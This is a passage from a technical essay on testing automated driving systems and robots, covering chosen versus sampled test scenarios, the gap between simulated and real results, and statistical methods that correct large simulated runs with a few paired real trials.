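| Tests in the class, chosen scenarios | 200 | 200 |
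| Expected *θ* afterwards, sampled operation | 0.000037 | 0.000037 |
| Expected *θ* afterwards, chosen scenarios | Almost 0 | 0.000096 |

If the fault is in the rare class, the chance that all 200 chosen tests there miss it is about 1 in 1.4 billion. If it is in the common class, the 200 tests there have only a 4% chance of finding it, because testers run the other 9,800 elsewhere. Sampling has a 63% chance of finding the fault in either case. Its expected failure rate of 0.000037 is an average of two possible outcomes, in which the car either has no fault left or still fails in 1 of every 10,000 scenarios.

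The two methods break even when the faulty class makes up 1/*n* of operation, here 2%. More generally, chosen scenarios do better if the faulty class receives a larger share of the tests than it has of real operation. (Zhao and colleagues' text says that chosen scenarios also leave the lower failure probability when the class is common, but this is a slip, since their algebra gives the opposite.)

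If the fault is spread evenly over the classes, as a perception error might be, the division into classes makes no difference. Chosen scenarios then reduce risk more than sampled operation only if each one is more likely to trigger the fault than a random scenario is.

Testers could also give each class tests in proportion to its share of operation. In this model, they would then never do worse on average than random sampling. The rare class would get exactly ten tests, but the expected failure probability would fall only from 0.000037 to 0.000035. To do much better than sampling, testers must depart from the natural frequencies, which also risks doing much worse.

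The comparison also depends on how many tests of each kind testers can afford. Frankl and colleagues show that, for small probabilities, chosen tests are better when the number of tests multiplied by each test's chance of finding the fault is higher than it is for sampled tests. To match sampling when the fault is in the common class, testers would need 250,000 chosen scenarios, 25 times the number of sampled ones. They might be able to afford that if they ran the chosen scenarios in a simulator and the sampled ones on the road. But they could also sample operation in the simulator, which would remove the cost advantage.

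### Why the number of bugs found is a poor guide

Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers find and fix one fault after another while the program hardly becomes more reliable. In one of their examples, a program has a large fault that causes a failure in 1 of every 100 runs and five small faults that each cause one in 1 of every 1,000. Its failure probability is therefore 0.015. The developers can reach their target of 0.01 by fixing either the large fault or all five small ones.

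Suppose the testers run six chosen tests, one aimed at each fault. Four are each certain to reveal a small fault, and the other two each have a 1% chance of revealing theirs. These tests reach the target 2% of the time. Six sampled tests have a 9% chance of finding any fault, but they reach the target 6% of the time because the fault they find is usually the large one.

In this example, chosen tests still leave a lower average failure probability than sampling, 0.0109 compared with 0.0144. The better method depends on whether developers care about the average or about meeting a limit. Frankl and colleagues also cite preliminary results in which testers did better than sampling on average over many programs, but were more likely to deliver a program with an unacceptable failure probability.

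Field data show a similar problem with bug counts. *Software Metrics Programs* describes a large telecommunications system in which about 80% of the faults found before release were in modules where none were found afterwards. A high count before release may mean the module was tested well, and a low count afterwards may mean customers hardly used it. A developer who reports finding and fixing 500 failures in simulation has therefore not shown how much risk the repairs removed. That would require estimating how often each failure would have occurred in real use.

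The zero-failure bound applies only to sampled scenarios, so passing every chosen scenario doesn't put an upper bound on the failure probability. Frankl and colleagues consider chosen tests the only way to improve a system further when failures are very rare, but such tests cannot show that it has improved.

### When repairs are imperfect

The model assumes that every repair removes the whole fault and adds no new one. If one repair in five fails without anyone noticing, the expected failure probability in the rare-class example rises from almost zero to 0.00002 for chosen scenarios, and from 0.000037 to 0.000049 for sampling. Chosen scenarios still give the lower probability because the same bad repairs affect both methods, but the gap narrows.

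Sampled operation has an advantage when repairs can introduce new faults. If the average repair adds one failure per million scenarios, fixing a fault that causes one failure per ten million makes the car less safe on average. Chosen scenarios are more likely to reveal such rare faults, because testers deliberately include situations that hardly ever occur. Adams found that fixes to IBM's software could introduce new errors, and that most of the benefit came from removing a few frequent faults early. For most of the faults found later, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait for a problem than to install the fix in advance.

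A repair can also be too narrow. If a camera misses cyclists at dusk on every kind of road, but testers see the failure only in a class of roundabout scenarios, they may fix it only for roundabouts. Frankl and colleagues note that knowing the class of a failed test can make a fault easier to locate but can also lead to such a partial repair.

### When tests are not independent

A car that drives the same streets in the same weather meets many near-copies of the same scenario. If the 10,000 sampled scenarios consist of 1,000 groups of ten near-copies, they find faults no better than 1,000 independent tests would. For a fault in the common class, the expected failure probability after sampling is then 0.00009 instead of 0.000037. Chosen scenarios leave it at 0.000096, so sampling loses most of its advantage over them.

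Chosen scenarios can also repeat, for example when a search keeps returning to the same failure. With the same tenfold repetition, the 200 tests in the rare class count as only 20. The expected failure probability after these tests is 0.000012, still far below the result for sampling.

Making each test depend on earlier results, as the searches in the previous section do, can also help. If such a search raises the chance of finding the fault in the common class from 0.02% to 0.5% per test, 200 chosen tests do as well as 10,000 sampled ones. But if a fault appears without warning, earlier results can't guide the search toward it.

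### When there are several faults

When there are several separate failure regions, the expected failure probability is the sum of their contributions, and the better method can depend on how long testing lasts. Frankl and colleagues give an example with 20 faults, each in its own class. One fault causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and chosen tests are good at finding it. The other 19 each cause a failure in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and chosen tests almost never find them.

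| Number of tests | Expected *θ*, chosen tests | Expected *θ*, sampled tests |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

Chosen tests reduce risk more at first because they soon remove the largest fault, but then they make almost no progress, while sampling continues to find the smaller faults. However, if the remaining faults lie in rare classes that testers have thought to include, a long sampled run may miss faults that chosen tests find quickly.

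Several faults also strengthen the case for using both methods. Suppose a car has both faults from the earlier example, one in the rare class and one in the common class, each with a probability of 0.0001. Testers again have 10,000 tests:

| How testers divide the tests | Left by the rare-class fault | Left by the common-class fault | Total expected *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled | 0.000037 | 0.000037 | 0.000074 |
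| All chosen | Almost 0 | 0.000096 | 0.000096 |
| Half sampled, half chosen | Almost 0 | 0.000059 | 0.000059 |

An equal split does better than either method alone, because 100 chosen tests are enough to find the fault in the rare class. Testers would do better still in this case by sampling 90% of the scenarios, which reduces the total to 0.000045. But they can't calculate the best split in advance, because it depends on where the undiscovered faults are. It also changes with each repair, and Frankl and colleagues point out that testers will not know when a different method has become better.

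## How far do simulated results hold in the real world?

Chosen scenarios mostly run in a simulator, so fixing the failures they reveal makes a real car safer only if the real car has the same faults. A simulator causes a false alarm if the system fails in simulation but would have coped in reality, and false confidence if it passes in simulation but fails in reality.

False confidence is worse for safety than a false alarm. After a false alarm, engineers look for the fault, and a track test can show that it doesn't exist. Nobody investigates a pass, so a fault that doesn't appear in simulation stays in the car, and the first sign of it may be a crash. Zhao and colleagues call missed hazards catastrophic but say false alarms may be tolerable. False alarms are still a problem, because engineers may change software that worked.

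Testers can miss fewer real failures in simulation if they accept more false alarms. For example, if they require the simulated car to stay 2 m away from other vehicles, instead of merely not touching them, they will miss fewer real collisions but count more harmless cases as failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They think stricter criteria may be appropriate where false confidence has worse consequences than false alarms, but they want researchers to report how often each error occurs.

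### Where the errors come from

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. Any of them can make a simulated cut-in easier than the real event:

| Component | Example of an error that hides a failure |
|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | The simulated road is level, but the real one slopes downhill |
| Other road users | Simulated drivers always make room |
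| Sensors | The simulated camera has no glare from a low sun |
| Localisation (the car's estimate of its own position) | The simulated car knows exactly where it is in its lane |
| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated brakes respond at once |
| Computing hardware and timing | The simulation runs on a faster computer than the one in the car |

The same components can also cause false alarms, for example if the other drivers are unrealistically aggressive, as in the generated crashes that Peng and colleagues criticised.

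A simulator error changes the verdict only if the case is close to the line between passing and failing. In the earlier cut-in with an initial gap of 12 m, the benchmark driver had about 2 m to spare. If the simulator leaves out a delay of 0.1 seconds, the real margin is 0.56 m smaller and the verdict stays the same. If it leaves out a delay of 0.4 seconds, the real car crashes. With an initial gap of 20 m, leaving out even a full second would not change the verdict. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for one set of cases and not for another.

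Researchers have studied some components of simulation far more than others. In the review, 109 studies dealt with the realism of scenarios and other road users and 105 with sensors, but only seven with the car's estimate of its own position. Improving one component doesn't make the others more realistic, so a car with a perfectly simulated camera can still pass its tests too easily if the simulated drivers around it yield more readily than real ones.

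### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a real car to check simulated safety results. They built a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy) of a test site in California and ran the same driving software, Apollo, in the simulator and in a Lincoln saloon. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before stopping and the length of the hesitation. They classed a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre.

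About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues took two of these to the track, along with three safe cases that lay close to unsafe ones and two that lay well clear of them. A motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. They repeated most cases several times:

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 runs, including a collision | 3 runs |
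| Safe (5 cases) | 1 run | 14 runs |

The simulator was good at finding real problems. An unsafe simulated case led to an unsafe run on the track five times in eight, although only 2% of simulated cases were unsafe. Replaying the track data also showed that Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision, and that in four of the six unsafe runs it had switched back and forth between giving way and going first.

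The evidence that a simulated pass is reliable is much weaker. One of the 15 runs was unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, and the runs were repeats of only five cases. Even a low rate matters because so many cases pass. If 1 in 15 of the roughly 1,270 passing cases were unsafe on the track, that would be about 85 cases, compared with about 16 of the 26 failing ones, so most of the unsafe cases would be ones that had passed in simulation. The true number is probably below 85, because three of the five passing cases tested were close to unsafe ones, and the unsafe run came from one of those three.

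That case also shows why one real run is not enough to compare with the simulation. In the simulator, the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian. On the track, it came within 1.94 m in one run and stayed more than 5.7 m away in the other two. Three of the seven cases were safe in some track runs and unsafe in others. For such cases, testers have to repeat both the simulated and the real run and compare how often each is unsafe.

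Part of the variation came from the track equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate this from the simulator's errors, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four track runs and simulated each run again five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in position or timing. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the repeated simulations differed from one another by 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

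Repeated runs of the same simulation gave different results, which is a separate problem from the reality gap. The simulator itself always gave the same output for the same input, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs. A tester who ran each case only once could mistake this variation for a difference between simulation and reality.

These percentages come from one scenario and driving software from January 2019, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Track testing still took a lot of time and labour in later studies. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day for about 25 runs.

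### A model car and its virtual copy

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, could run hundreds of physical trials because they used a radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale on an 11 m track. They also built a virtual copy, with the camera, speed and steering matched to the real car's. Three neural networks with different designs kept the car in its lane using only camera images. Each drove 50 laps in both settings without leaving the track.

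The steering commands did not differ significantly between simulation and the real world, but the car's position on the road did. The physical car followed a less smooth path, perhaps because real images are noisier and real steering responds with a delay. Testers who compared only the networks' outputs would have missed this difference, because small steering errors change where the car goes and therefore what its camera records next.

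Stocco and colleagues then disturbed the camera images in 19 ways, each at five strengths. They also tried adversarial images, which contain small calculated changes meant to make the network steer the wrong way. The table counts severe failures, in which the car left the track and could not return. Each row covers the same number of laps in both settings.

| Disturbance | Laps per setting | Severe failures, virtual | Severe failures, physical |
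|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Reduced image quality | 45 | 6 | 8 |
| Adversarial images | 36 | 28 | 22 |

The virtual tests underestimated serious failures from blur and lighting, and overestimated those from adversarial images. For noise and weather, the virtual and physical totals were almost the same. If we also count less serious failures, where the car strayed off the road but recovered, the totals for all the disturbances except adversarial images are close, with 197 failures in 285 virtual laps and 206 in 285 physical ones. But the virtual car recovered more often, so these totals don't show the difference in severity.

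The experiment doesn't completely isolate the simulator's errors. Stocco and colleagues trained each network separately on virtual and on real images, so the two cars shared a design but didn't run identical software, and some of the difference may come from the training. The gap may also be a different size for a full-size car than for a model car driving at 5 km/h without traffic.

Simulation still helped Stocco and colleagues decide what to test physically. Even when the virtual car completes a lap, its network may be uncertain about how to steer. They report that testers could halve the number of physical tests by concentrating on cases where the network is highly uncertain.

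### When simulators disagree with each other

The choice of simulator affects the results too. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) replicated tests of driver-assistance software in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several experiments in which the same system got different results in different simulators.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) used such disagreement to improve predictions. It ran lane-keeping software in two simulators and gave priority to failures that occurred in both. Together, the two simulators predicted failures on a digital twin better than either did alone. The digital twin was itself a simulation of a small-scale car, so the experiment doesn't show that two simulators predict real failures better than one. Prioritising failures that occur in both simulators mainly helps against false alarms. To guard against false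 confidence, testers would also have to investigate cases that fail in only one. Even a pass in both is weak evidence if neither simulator models glare, for example.

More recent work combines simulators of different fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce the real system. A low-fidelity simulator gives the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and moves the car with simple equations. A high-fidelity one generates sensor data and models the physics in detail, so it takes longer to run. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds. The pass/fail verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. These percentages don't apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers deliberately collected both passing and failing scenarios.

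Some failures never appeared in the lower-fidelity simulator. Six searches for dangerous cut-ins ran 3,675 tests there and found no failure that also occurred in the high-fidelity simulator. Six searches of the same length in the high-fidelity simulator ran only 1,920 tests but found 772 failures.

SimFusion trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two simulators will agree. It runs the scenario in the lower-fidelity simulator if agreement is likely, and in the high-fidelity one otherwise. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures as high-fidelity testing alone, with 31% fewer high-fidelity runs. Much of this gain seems to come simply from using both simulators. For FrenetiX, SimFusion found 44 failures per search, 22% more than a version that picked the simulator at random. The random version must therefore have found about 36, compared with 16 for high-fidelity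 testing alone.

SimFusion is useful for finding failures, but its passes are less trustworthy and are poor evidence of safety. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the lower-fidelity simulator and reran them in the high-fidelity one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. They treated the high-fidelity simulator's results as correct, so their study doesn't show how many of the failures would happen on a road.

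### Learned simulators that avoid crashes

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded driving how a scene develops. Given the current camera image and a planned path, it generates a video of what could happen next. Developers can use it to test a plan without programming the road, the other drivers or the physics. But the recordings contain almost no crashes, partly because the people who collect them brake or steer away when a situation becomes dangerous.

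*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) shows how this affects the results. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision and gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, the image from half a second before impact. They also supplied the car's actual path, but no information about what other road users would do. Vista generated a collision in 9 scenes and GEM in 12.

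The models avoided the crashes in several ways. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, either the car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In other scenes, the other vehicle changed course or vanished. The first error is especially misleading for testers, because a plan that fails to brake can pass if the simulated car brakes anyway.

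The researchers then trained their own model on ordinary driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes. It generated the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. The test scenes and the crash clips came from different videos in the same collection, so the model may do worse on other footage. A small trial with a real van suggests that the improvement carries over to some extent. A pedestrian dummy crossed in front of the van in six trials, and the researchers used each model to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, they always chose to brake when using the new model, as the human driver did, but only 30% of the time when using Vista.

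Training on crashes also made false alarms more common. The new model generated a collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the crash collection, compared with 2% for each of the older models. On clips from an ordinary driving dataset, none of the three models had a false alarm rate above 1%. Even 1% is too high for estimating a failure probability directly. If 1 in 1,000 scenes were about to end in a crash, a model with that rate would generate about ten false collisions for every real crash.

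### From matching signals to matching verdicts

Researchers measure the reality gap by comparing simulated and real camera images, the objects that the software detects in them, the paths that the car follows, or the test results. A match at one of these stages doesn't guarantee a match at the next. More realistic images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a collision, as in the 12 m cut-in.

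In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 of the 235 studies compared simulated and real sensor data or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour, 37 compared vehicle dynamics and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies made at least two of these comparisons, nine made at least three, and three made all four. Most studies therefore can't show whether an error in the sensor data changes what the car does or whether it passes the test. A study that makes all four comparisons still has to connect them, for example by changing only the sensor model and checking whether the test verdicts change.

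The comparison also needs a suitable real reference. Only 55 studies used a reference in which the road scene, sensing and control were all real, and five of those used recorded data without any physical experiment. Recorded data can be used to check whether a simulated camera image looks right, but it doesn't include what the camera would have seen if the car had braked earlier.

To compare verdicts, testers run each case both in reality and in simulation, then count the four combinations of pass and fail, as in the table of track runs above. The verdicts agreed in 19 of those 23 runs (83%), but overall agreement is a poor summary. If a car fails in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios, a simulator in which it always passes is useless, yet it would agree with reality 99.9% of the time. The two kinds of error therefore need separate rates. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 7% were unsafe on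 the track (false confidence), and of those that were unsafe in simulation, 38% were safe on the track (false alarms).

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired trials that report all four counts and separate routine cases from those close to the pass mark. Researchers could reuse few existing results in this way, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

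*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) presents Surrealist, software that takes the log of a real drone flight and adjusts a simulated scene until the simulated drone behaves as the real one did. It then alters the scene to look for failures. After the method revealed faults that manual testing had missed, ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, adopted it as a check before each software release. Reproducing a real flight gives testers some reason to trust the simulator in scenes close to the recorded one. That reason weakens as the search moves obstacles further from their original places, so a simulated failure far from any recorded flight needs its own physical test.

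### Matching the failure rate

Testers who want to estimate risk may care less about individual cases than about whether the simulator gives the right failure probability. Zhao and colleagues propose a test for this, which they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if

$$\Pr\left(|\hat\theta_s-\hat\theta_r|<\varepsilon\right)>1-\alpha,$$

where *θ̂_s* and *θ̂_r* are the failure probabilities estimated from simulated and real scenarios, *ε* is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − *α* is the required confidence.

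In their invented example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%. A real car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios sampled from operation, a rate of 3.4%. The simulated car has 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios, or 2.25%. The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.034\times 0.966}{500}+\frac{0.0225\times 0.9775}{2{,}000}}\approx 0.0088,$$

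or 0.88 percentage points. If the true difference follows a normal distribution around the observed one, the probability that it lies within the tolerance is 0.83. This is below 0.95, so the simulator fails.

The test by Zhao and colleagues is stricter than an ordinary significance test because it requires evidence that the two rates are close. An ordinary test would have found no significant difference between them (*p* ≈ 0.19). Testers might take that result as approval of the simulator, but two small samples rarely differ significantly, even if the simulator is poor.

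The difference between the two estimates comes from chance in the simulated sample, chance in the real sample and the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce only the first. In the example, the 500 real scenarios account for 86% of the variance, so if the simulated rate stayed the same, even unlimited simulated runs would raise the probability only from 0.83 to 0.85. Zhao and colleagues reach 0.91 with double the runs, 4,000, but mainly because the simulated rate in their example also rises, to 2.55%.

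Zhao and colleagues then suppose that the developers improve the simulator and find 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, a rate of 2.9%. The probability rises to just over 0.95 and the simulator passes. But the developers have judged the new version against the same 500 real scenarios as the old one. If they can keep adjusting the simulator until it passes, they can match the real rate without correcting the error. For example, if glare caused the real near misses, the developers could raise the simulated rate to 3.4% by making other drivers brake harder, but glare would still never affect the simulated car. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that two close estimates can come from very different failures. Developers can make this less likely by testing the adjusted simulator against new real scenarios and by comparing the kinds of failure as well as their number.

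The test is also too lenient when failures are rare. If the real car failed in 5 of the 500 scenarios and the simulated car never failed, the calculated probability would be 0.99. The simulator would still pass, because the tolerance of 2 percentage points is twice the real car's 1% failure rate. Zhao and colleagues note that the relative error often matters more in practice.

A smaller tolerance doesn't help if the real sample contains no failures. A car that fails in 2 of every 10,000 scenarios has a 90% chance of completing 500 without a failure. If the simulated car doesn't fail either, both estimated failure rates and the calculated standard error are zero. The formula then gives complete certainty that the simulator is right, although the zero-failure bound shows only that the real car fails in less than 0.6% of scenarios, a limit 30 times its true rate. Zhao and colleagues accept that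 their normal approximation breaks down here. They regard a failed test as a useful warning, but think trust in a simulator also requires evidence about the quality of its physical models and its development, which formal qualification procedures examine.

After the simulator passes, testers run it 50,000 times and observe 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulated rate. The 500 real scenarios give an estimate of 3.4% for the real rate, with an interval of 1.8% to 5.0%. The simulated interval excludes that estimate because it describes only the simulator. To make it cover real risk, testers would have to widen it by at least the tolerance of 2 percentage points on each side, to 0.7% to 5.0%. That is wider than the interval from the real scenarios alone, so the 50,000 runs have not made the estimate of real risk more precise. To gain precision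 from the runs, testers need to measure the simulator's bias in paired trials and correct for it.

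## How can a few real trials correct many simulated ones?

In a paired trial, testers run the same case in reality and in simulation. They can record a real drive and rebuild the scene in the simulator, or measure the positions of objects on a robot's table and place virtual objects to match. The average difference between the real and simulated results shows how far off the simulator is on average, and testers can use it to correct a much larger set of simulated runs.

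In the example by Zhao and colleagues, a car had 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, and its simulated counterpart had 1,415 in 50,000 runs. Suppose the testers also rebuild each of the 500 real scenarios in the simulator and get these results:

| | Near miss in simulation | No near miss in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss in reality | 12 | 5 |
| No near miss in reality | 2 | 481 |

The near-miss rate in these scenarios was 3.4% in reality and 2.8% in simulation, so the simulator underestimated it by 0.6 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 2.83% rate from the 50,000 simulated runs gives a corrected estimate of 3.43%.

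### Why the simulator's bias cancels

In general, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-S_i).$$

The first term is the average result of *N* simulated runs. The second is the average difference between the real result *R* and the simulated result *S* across *n* pairs.

Suppose the true real average is *μ* and the simulator's is *μ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. On average, the first term equals *μ* + *b* and the second equals *μ* − (*μ* + *b*), or −*b*, so their sum is *μ* whatever the size or cause of the bias. This works only if the pairs and the additional runs come from the same operational profile. If the additional runs contain more motorway driving than the pairs, for example, the bias may differ between the two terms and fail to cancel.

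An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With many simulated runs, nearly all the remaining error comes from differences between the simulated and real results within each pair. In the example, these results differed in only 7 of 500 pairs, so the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for the real scenarios alone. The 95% interval narrows from 1.8–5.0% to 2.4–4.5%. Without the simulator, the testers would have needed about 1,150 real scenarios for the same precision.

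If the simulated car never had a near miss, each difference would equal the real result, and the estimate would be the same as one based on the real scenarios alone. A simulator that produced near misses at random would make the estimate worse, because the differences would vary more than the real results do.

### Robot arms and an imperfect simulator

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It suits tasks such as classifying galaxies, where experts can label only a few images and a computer model labels the rest less reliably. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robot arms in a method called SureSim.

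In their first experiment, the researchers trained a robot arm to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. In the real trials, the arm scored 0 for no grasp, 0.25 for letting the object slip, 0.5 or 0.75 for getting further, and 1 for completing the task. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they have no linear relationship. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. This took over 25% fewer hardware trials than real testing alone would have needed.

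The second experiment used π0, a general-purpose robot model, and placed each object at one of four positions. The correlation was 0.59, and SureSim saved just over 20% of the hardware trials. When the researchers left out the fourth position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation no longer helped.

The fourth position was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation, so that contrast probably explains most of the correlation. Among the three easier positions, the simulator did not usefully predict where the real arm would do better or worse. A driving simulator could have the same weakness if it correctly predicted more near misses at junctions than on motorways but could not predict which junction encounters go wrong. Testers therefore have to measure the correlation over the same range of cases they want an estimate for.

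Badithela and colleagues also improved the match between simulated and real results without more real trials. The arm's software makes some random choices, so a single simulated run can differ from the real one by chance. To reduce this noise, they used the same random seed in both settings and, for each real position, averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting points.

One weakness is that the additional simulated objects came from a different collection, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The researchers removed simulated objects unlike any in the real set. If those that remained were still easier to grasp than the real ones, the corrected score would be too high, and comparing the pairs would not reveal the error.

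### How much correction to apply

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used a related technique called control variates, which lets testers choose how strongly the simulation influences the estimate. They multiply every simulated result by a coefficient *β*:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta S_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\beta S_i).$$

Here *k* is the number of simulation-only runs. Setting *β* to 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. For any fixed *β*, the bias still cancels. With the best choice of *β*, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

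$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(R),$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. Without simulation, it would be Var(*R*)/*n*, so the term subtracted inside the brackets is the share of variance that simulation removes. For 100 pairs and 10,000 additional simulated runs, *k*/(*k* + *n*) is 0.99. A correlation of 0.5 then cuts the variance by 0.99 × 0.25, or about a quarter, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by about four fifths:

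| Correlation | Cut in variance | Real trials needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.9% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 48.5% | 194 |
| 0.9 | 80.2% | 505 |
| 0.99 | 97.0% | 3,378 |

Even unlimited simulation would raise the 24.8% only to 25% and the 80.2% only to 81%. Beyond a few thousand runs, testers gain more by improving how well the simulator predicts individual results than by running it more often.

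The choice of *β* matters most when the correlation *ρ* is weak. If real and simulated results vary equally, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − *ρ*) times that of the real results. Full correction (*β* = 1) therefore helps only if the correlation is above 0.5. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) suggests *β* = 0.5 as a more cautious setting, which helps whenever the correlation is above 0.25.

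### Sim2Val on cars and a walking robot

Luo, Yang and colleagues tried their method on simulated driving, on real driving at junctions and on bends, and on a four-legged robot:

| Setting | Pairs | Additional cheap runs | Cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving at junctions | 565 | 1,320 | Up to 22%, or 35% with a learned predictor |
| Real driving at junctions | 138 | 781 | 82–83% |
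| Real driving on bends | 75 | 423 | 70–74% |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 400 | 0.3%, or 6% with a learned predictor |

The first setting involved no real driving. A more demanding simulation, in which other road users react to the car, stood in for real trials, and a simpler one without those reactions supplied the simulated trials. The correlation between their results was only about 0.43 for the share of cases with a time to collision below one second. The researchers improved on this by training a small neural network to predict the more demanding simulation's result from the simpler one's result and features of the scene.

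The real-driving experiment used a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, and ran the same driving software in both settings. The correlations were above 0.9. At junctions, 138 real events combined with simulation estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle as precisely as about 807 real events alone would have. This is the strongest result for driving, but it concerns average distances rather than failures. Similar distances are also to be expected, at least in ordinary traffic, because the simulated car starts from a recording of the real drive and runs the same software.

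When the robot had to walk at a commanded speed and direction, the correlation between its real and simulated errors was only 0.07. A learned predictor raised the correlation to about 0.6, but training it used 40 or 50 of the 200 pairs. Luo and colleagues equate the resulting 6% cut in variance with 38% more real tests. A 6% cut normally corresponds to about 6% more tests, so the 38% figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training.

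Badithela and colleagues criticise Sim2Val's confidence intervals because they rely on a variance estimated from the pairs. With few pairs, that estimate may be too low and the interval too narrow. When they tested such intervals in simulation, the intervals seemed to miss the true value more often as more simulated runs were added. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of pairs. In the same tests, they were always narrower than intervals without the extra simulation, while Sim2Val's were no longer narrower at higher confidence levels. At 90% confidence, SureSim may narrow the interval less than Sim2Val does. For SureSim's first experiment, Sim2Val's formula would give an interval about 28% narrower than without simulation, twice the reduction that SureSim achieved.

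### A comparison with 300 real trials

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the same kind of correction into MetaFine, a framework for testing robot arms on delicate tasks. An arm had to grasp an E-shaped object. For π0 and a later model, π0.5, they ran 1,000 simulations and three separate sets of 20 pairs, plus 300 real trials of each model as a reference.

| Estimate of the success rate | π0.5 | π0 |
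|---|---|---|
| 20 real trials alone, three sets | 75%, 55%, 75% | 65%, 65%, 55% |
| Corrected simulation, three sets | 70%, 66%, 71% | 57%, 57%, 62% |
| 300 real trials | 65% | 60% |

The standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. The largest error fell from 10 to 6 points for π0.5 and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π0.

These gains are probably mostly luck. Real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs for π0.5 and in 15 of 60 for π0, so the correlations were about 0.32 and 0.48. Both are below 0.5, so a full-strength correction should have made the estimates slightly less stable. With 20 pairs, the disagreements imply a standard error of about 12 points for π0.5 and 11 for π0, compared with 10 or 11 for 20 real trials alone. Three sets are too few to measure the spread of the estimates reliably. With the best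 *β*, Sim2Val's formula predicts cuts in variance of about 10% and 22%, which are useful but far smaller than the table suggests.

### Reusing evidence from earlier software

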